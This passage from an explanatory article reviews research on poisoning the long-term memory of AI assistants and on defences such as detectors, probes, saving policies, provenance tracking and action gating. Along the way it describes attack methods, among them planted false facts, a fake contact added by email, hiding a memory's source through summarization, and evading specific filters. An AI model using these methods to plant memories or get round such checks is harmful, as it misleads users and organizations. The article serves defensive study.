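The best scanner, the open-weight model Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the attacks and located about 96% to 98% of them. The smallest model located only 34% to 47%. None of the scanners flagged a harmless document. But the attacks came from 20 fixed templates, so these results don't show how a scanner would do against the adaptive attack.

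The team also trained small classifiers, called activation probes, on the models' internal states as they processed clean and poisoned documents. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen poisoned document higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With 125 source documents, the best single-layer probes reached 0.93 to 0.99.

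A probe adds little computation because the model is processing the document anyway, but only someone with access to the model's internal states can run one. AUROC doesn't measure how many false alarms a product would get, because that depends on the cutoff its developers choose. A probe detects a poisoned document whether or not the document would succeed in planting a memory. On GPT-OSS-20B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.99, although the model saved none of the planted memories in the same set of tests.

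### False facts that contain no instructions

Many companies already run prompt-injection detectors, which could in principle also protect memory. Dash and colleagues tested four of them against their six kinds of memory attack. They separated attacks with recognizable wording, such as commands to remember something, from attacks that look like ordinary content, such as a false fact or an invented record of a past success.

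| Detector | Recognizable attacks caught | Ordinary-looking attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| PIGuard, retrained on memory attacks | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |

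DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more often than attacks. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model, did best. Retraining helped the two smaller detectors catch more of the attacks that looked ordinary, but no detector caught half of them.

Dash and colleagues explain that these detectors look for text that tries to command the model, but a memory attack doesn't need a command. In one of their examples, a document about an office network describes re-entering a password at a certain address as standard procedure. The assistant may save this because it looks like useful workplace information. Whether the saved information is harmful depends on who owns the address, which isn't stated in the text.

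*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi helps build, by planting plain false statements in it. One said that the user had 15 Spotify playlists when the real number was 20. The system's filter had caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test, but it blocked none of the 360 false memories. These made up 1.2% of the stored text and reduced the assistant's accuracy on a memory benchmark from 85% to 30%. The attacker knew the benchmark questions in advance, which helps explain the size of the drop. A better text filter would not solve the problem, because nothing in the text shows that the number of playlists is wrong.

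### Judging each memory before saving it

A product can instead ask whether a candidate memory is worth the risk. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested this on five memory systems acting as office assistants, using 16 attacks sent by email or calendar invitation. They wrote three saving policies. The first asks a language model whether the memory would be useful. The second has the model score the memory from 0 to 1 on four qualities, then calculates

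usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability

vulnerability = instruction score × (1 − origin score)

and saves the memory if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction scores 1, a contact detail 0.1 and a fact 0. A client's email has an origin score of 0.5.

The second formula has an obvious gap. Anything classified as a contact detail never has a vulnerability above 0.1, even if it comes from a stranger. An outright instruction in a client's email has a vulnerability of 0.5, so it passes too. In the tests, this policy still admitted 70% to 84% of the planted memories when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge.

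Under the third policy, one model uses a seven-item checklist to reject any memory that could harmfully change the agent's behavior, and a second model looks for signs that the attack has misled the first. This lowered the share of planted memories that were saved to an average of 15% with three of the four models. The fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, handled the checklist badly and saved 77% of them.

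Torres and colleagues then added a screen that checks memories again when the agent retrieves them. Without a defense, attacks changed the agent's behavior about 60% of the time overall. With the strictest policy and the screen together, they changed it less than 12% of the time on average with the three better models and 20% of the time with Llama.

The researchers measured usefulness with questions and tasks based on a simulated work week of 32 emails and calendar events. They scored how closely answers matched the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. On the memory system A-Mem, this score fell by at most 0.04 with the better models. Llama and the memory system ExpeL lost more under stricter policies. The researchers chose the weights in their formulas by intuition and didn't test attackers who knew about the defence and could try to make the email score well on the checklist.

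### Closing memory after outside text

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a defence that relies on a fixed rule rather than the model's judgment. Once the model has read untrusted text, the surrounding software treats the whole conversation as contaminated. The model can still summarize or classify the text, but the software blocks high-risk actions or asks for approval. The model can't lift these restrictions itself, so they stay in place until the context is cleared or an outside check lifts them.

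When a product treats memory writes as high-risk, this rule becomes the kind of defence that Rehberger thought OpenAI should have used in 2024. A recipe page couldn't add the grocer to the assistant's memory, however persuasive it was. But a cook who had just read the recipe with the assistant would need at least one extra step to have it remember to use less salt next time.

The rule has to cover every way into memory. If a separate summarizer writes memories after the conversation, disabling the assistant's memory tool won't stop it. The order of events also matters. ZombieAgent got around OpenAI's separation of connectors and memory by reading memory first.

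### Recording where a memory came from

If a product saves the source with each memory, it can later treat a preference the user typed differently from one found on a web page. An investigator can also use the saved sources to find every memory that came from a malicious document.

It is easy to lose track of where a memory came from, because when an assistant reads the recipe page and writes a note in its own words, the assistant is technically the note's author. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) addresses this by recording which earlier memories influenced each new one. Every entry carries a digital signature, and each link to an earlier entry is weighted by how strongly that entry influenced the new text. If strong links connect a memory to an outside source, the software treats the memory as untrusted. The assistant can still use it in conversation, but the software blocks sensitive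 actions that rely on it.

In a scripted test with three kinds of attack, signatures alone stopped one and the full system stopped all three. It is hard to decide how strong a link must be to count, because influence becomes harder to detect each time the assistant rewrites something. In one simulation, a cutoff of 0.30 was low enough to trace influence through one rewrite, but five rewrites required 0.10. A lower cutoff will presumably also link more harmless notes to outside text.

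*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) argues that a defence shouldn't rely on estimating influence. An attacker can hide a memory's source by getting the assistant to summarize the text, getting a trusted tool to repeat it, or planting the same claim in several places. Against a defence modelled on MemLineage, these methods succeeded 47% of the time on average. Louck's design automatically labels anything the assistant writes from untrusted text as untrusted, along with the output of any tool that received such text, and rewording can't raise the label.

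The design requires the software to label each source correctly when the text arrives. A trusted tool would still get a trusted label even if an attacker had taken it over.

### Filtering what comes back

Source labels can also affect which memories the assistant retrieves. Aegis adds a term for trust to its ranking:

score = *a* × similarity + *b* × trust

An untrusted memory can still outrank a trusted one if it is similar enough to the question to make up for its lower trust. At the product's original setting, this took a similarity advantage of more than 0.175. The planted statements were worded like the questions, which gained them 0.32, so the trust term made no measurable difference.

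Karunanidhi then increased the weight on trust. Similarity could now add at most 0.45 to the score, while untrusted text lost 0.245, so an untrusted memory needed a similarity advantage of about 0.54 to outrank a trusted one. In a test where most untrusted text was harmless, this raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%. But when the correct answers themselves came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded them all and accuracy fell to 4%. This would affect a cook who gets most of their recipes from the web. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many untrusted memories can appear instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't built this.

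A model can also check each retrieved memory. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the cost of such a check when there was no attack, along with that of three defenses that screen messages before saving them. The test used five long conversations from a public benchmark and ran each defense three times.

The retrieval check dropped only 2.2% of the memories it assessed, but it assessed ten per question and withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of the questions. In a blind review of 50 dropped memories, the reviewer found good reason to distrust only two. The check received each memory without the question or the message the memory came from, so it had little evidence to use. A check before saving assesses each message once, while a check at retrieval can reject the same harmless memory every time it is retrieved. The model-based check before saving blocked 0.4% of messages.

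These mistakes didn't measurably reduce the accuracy of answers, though the experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points. The defences added between 0% and 4.5% to the number of tokens processed. The two that added 0% never blocked anything. One looked for eight fixed phrases, and the other was designed to block messages that didn't come from the user. The benchmark counted every message as the user's, so the second defence's real drawbacks are still unknown.

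### Limiting what a memory can do

The last chance to stop an attack comes just before the assistant acts. Louck's design lets an untrusted memory influence ordinary answers, but not decide a detail such as who receives a payment. The action can go ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm that detail or the user approves it. The approval covers one action and works once, so it no longer applies if a memory later changes the recipient.

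Louck tested this on eight models. Without a defense, direct attacks produced a harmful action 84% of the time, and attacks that hid their source did so 68% of the time. With the defense, neither succeeded. All legitimate actions with two trusted confirmations went through, and the rest needed the user's approval. When Louck removed the confirmation route in another test, the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%, which suggests roughly how much a simple ban on untrusted information would reduce task completion. Each check takes about a millionth of a second because it needs no extra model call.

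Louck built both the defense and the benchmark, so an independent test would be valuable. The defense deliberately does not try to prevent biased answers. The assistant could still recommend the grocer named in a planted memory, but it would have to ask before placing an order there based on that memory. This makes the defense much more useful for an agent that handles money than for one that mainly gives advice.

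### What companies provide

In June 2026, Microsoft described several of these measures in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Classifiers look for prompt injection and remove it before anything enters memory. A check called Task Adherence compares each explicit memory write with what the user asked for. Organizations can control the memory feature for all their users, and their audit logs now record when a memory changes, which they did not in April.

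Microsoft's design principles go further and call for recording where a memory came from before saving it, enforcing access limits outside the model, and checking memories again at retrieval for relevance and tampering. The company says these principles show where it is heading, so they aren't a list of finished features. It gives no success rates for its classifiers or Task Adherence. Content can also enter memory without an explicit write, and a classifier trained on prompt injection may miss the kind of false fact that detectors missed in Dash's tests.

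OpenAI and Anthropic offer temporary chats, which are a sensible place to open an unfamiliar document, but the user has to think of using one before opening it. Google has added temporary chats to Gemini too, according to an announcement cited by Pulipaka and colleagues. Switching memory off removes both the risk from memory and all its benefits.

Deleting a bad memory may not undo the damage, because newer entries may already repeat its content, as they often did in Yang and colleagues' tests. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites research that found leftover content after incomplete deletions and called verified forgetting an open problem. A product that recorded which memories were derived from others could offer to delete them together.

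### Can users judge a request to save something?

Asking the user before each save would probably work for facts about the users themselves, but claims about other people are much harder to judge. One of the emails that Torres and colleagues tested announces a small change in how a client handles proposals. It introduces a new colleague in records and compliance, who is really the attacker, and asks the reader to include this person on proposals and contracts. An employee asked to save this contact has no obvious reason to refuse, and would have to call the client to check whether the contact is real.

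Showing where a memory came from would help users judge whether to approve it. An outside company's name next to the approval request might prompt that judgement, while a tidy summary with no source would not. Users would also need to see the exact text, because they can't approve a detail that the summary leaves out.

The approval shouldn't be an ordinary chat message either, because a delayed command like the one Dash and colleagues tested can turn a harmless "yes" into permission to save. A separate button that only the user can press would prevent this, provided the request shows what will be saved.

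Too many requests would make people careless. If an assistant asked ten times a day and met one attack a year, its user would see about 3,650 requests a year, only one of them harmful. Microsoft also points out that memory updates usually happen separately from the user's interactions. A product that saves memories in the background would have to interrupt the user later, when they may not remember the document.

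People may find it easier to judge an action than a memory. "Send this contract to someone at an outside staffing company?" is a more concrete question than whether to save a new contact, and it comes up only when the model is about to act. The studies used simulated users, so they don't show how often real people would answer either question correctly.
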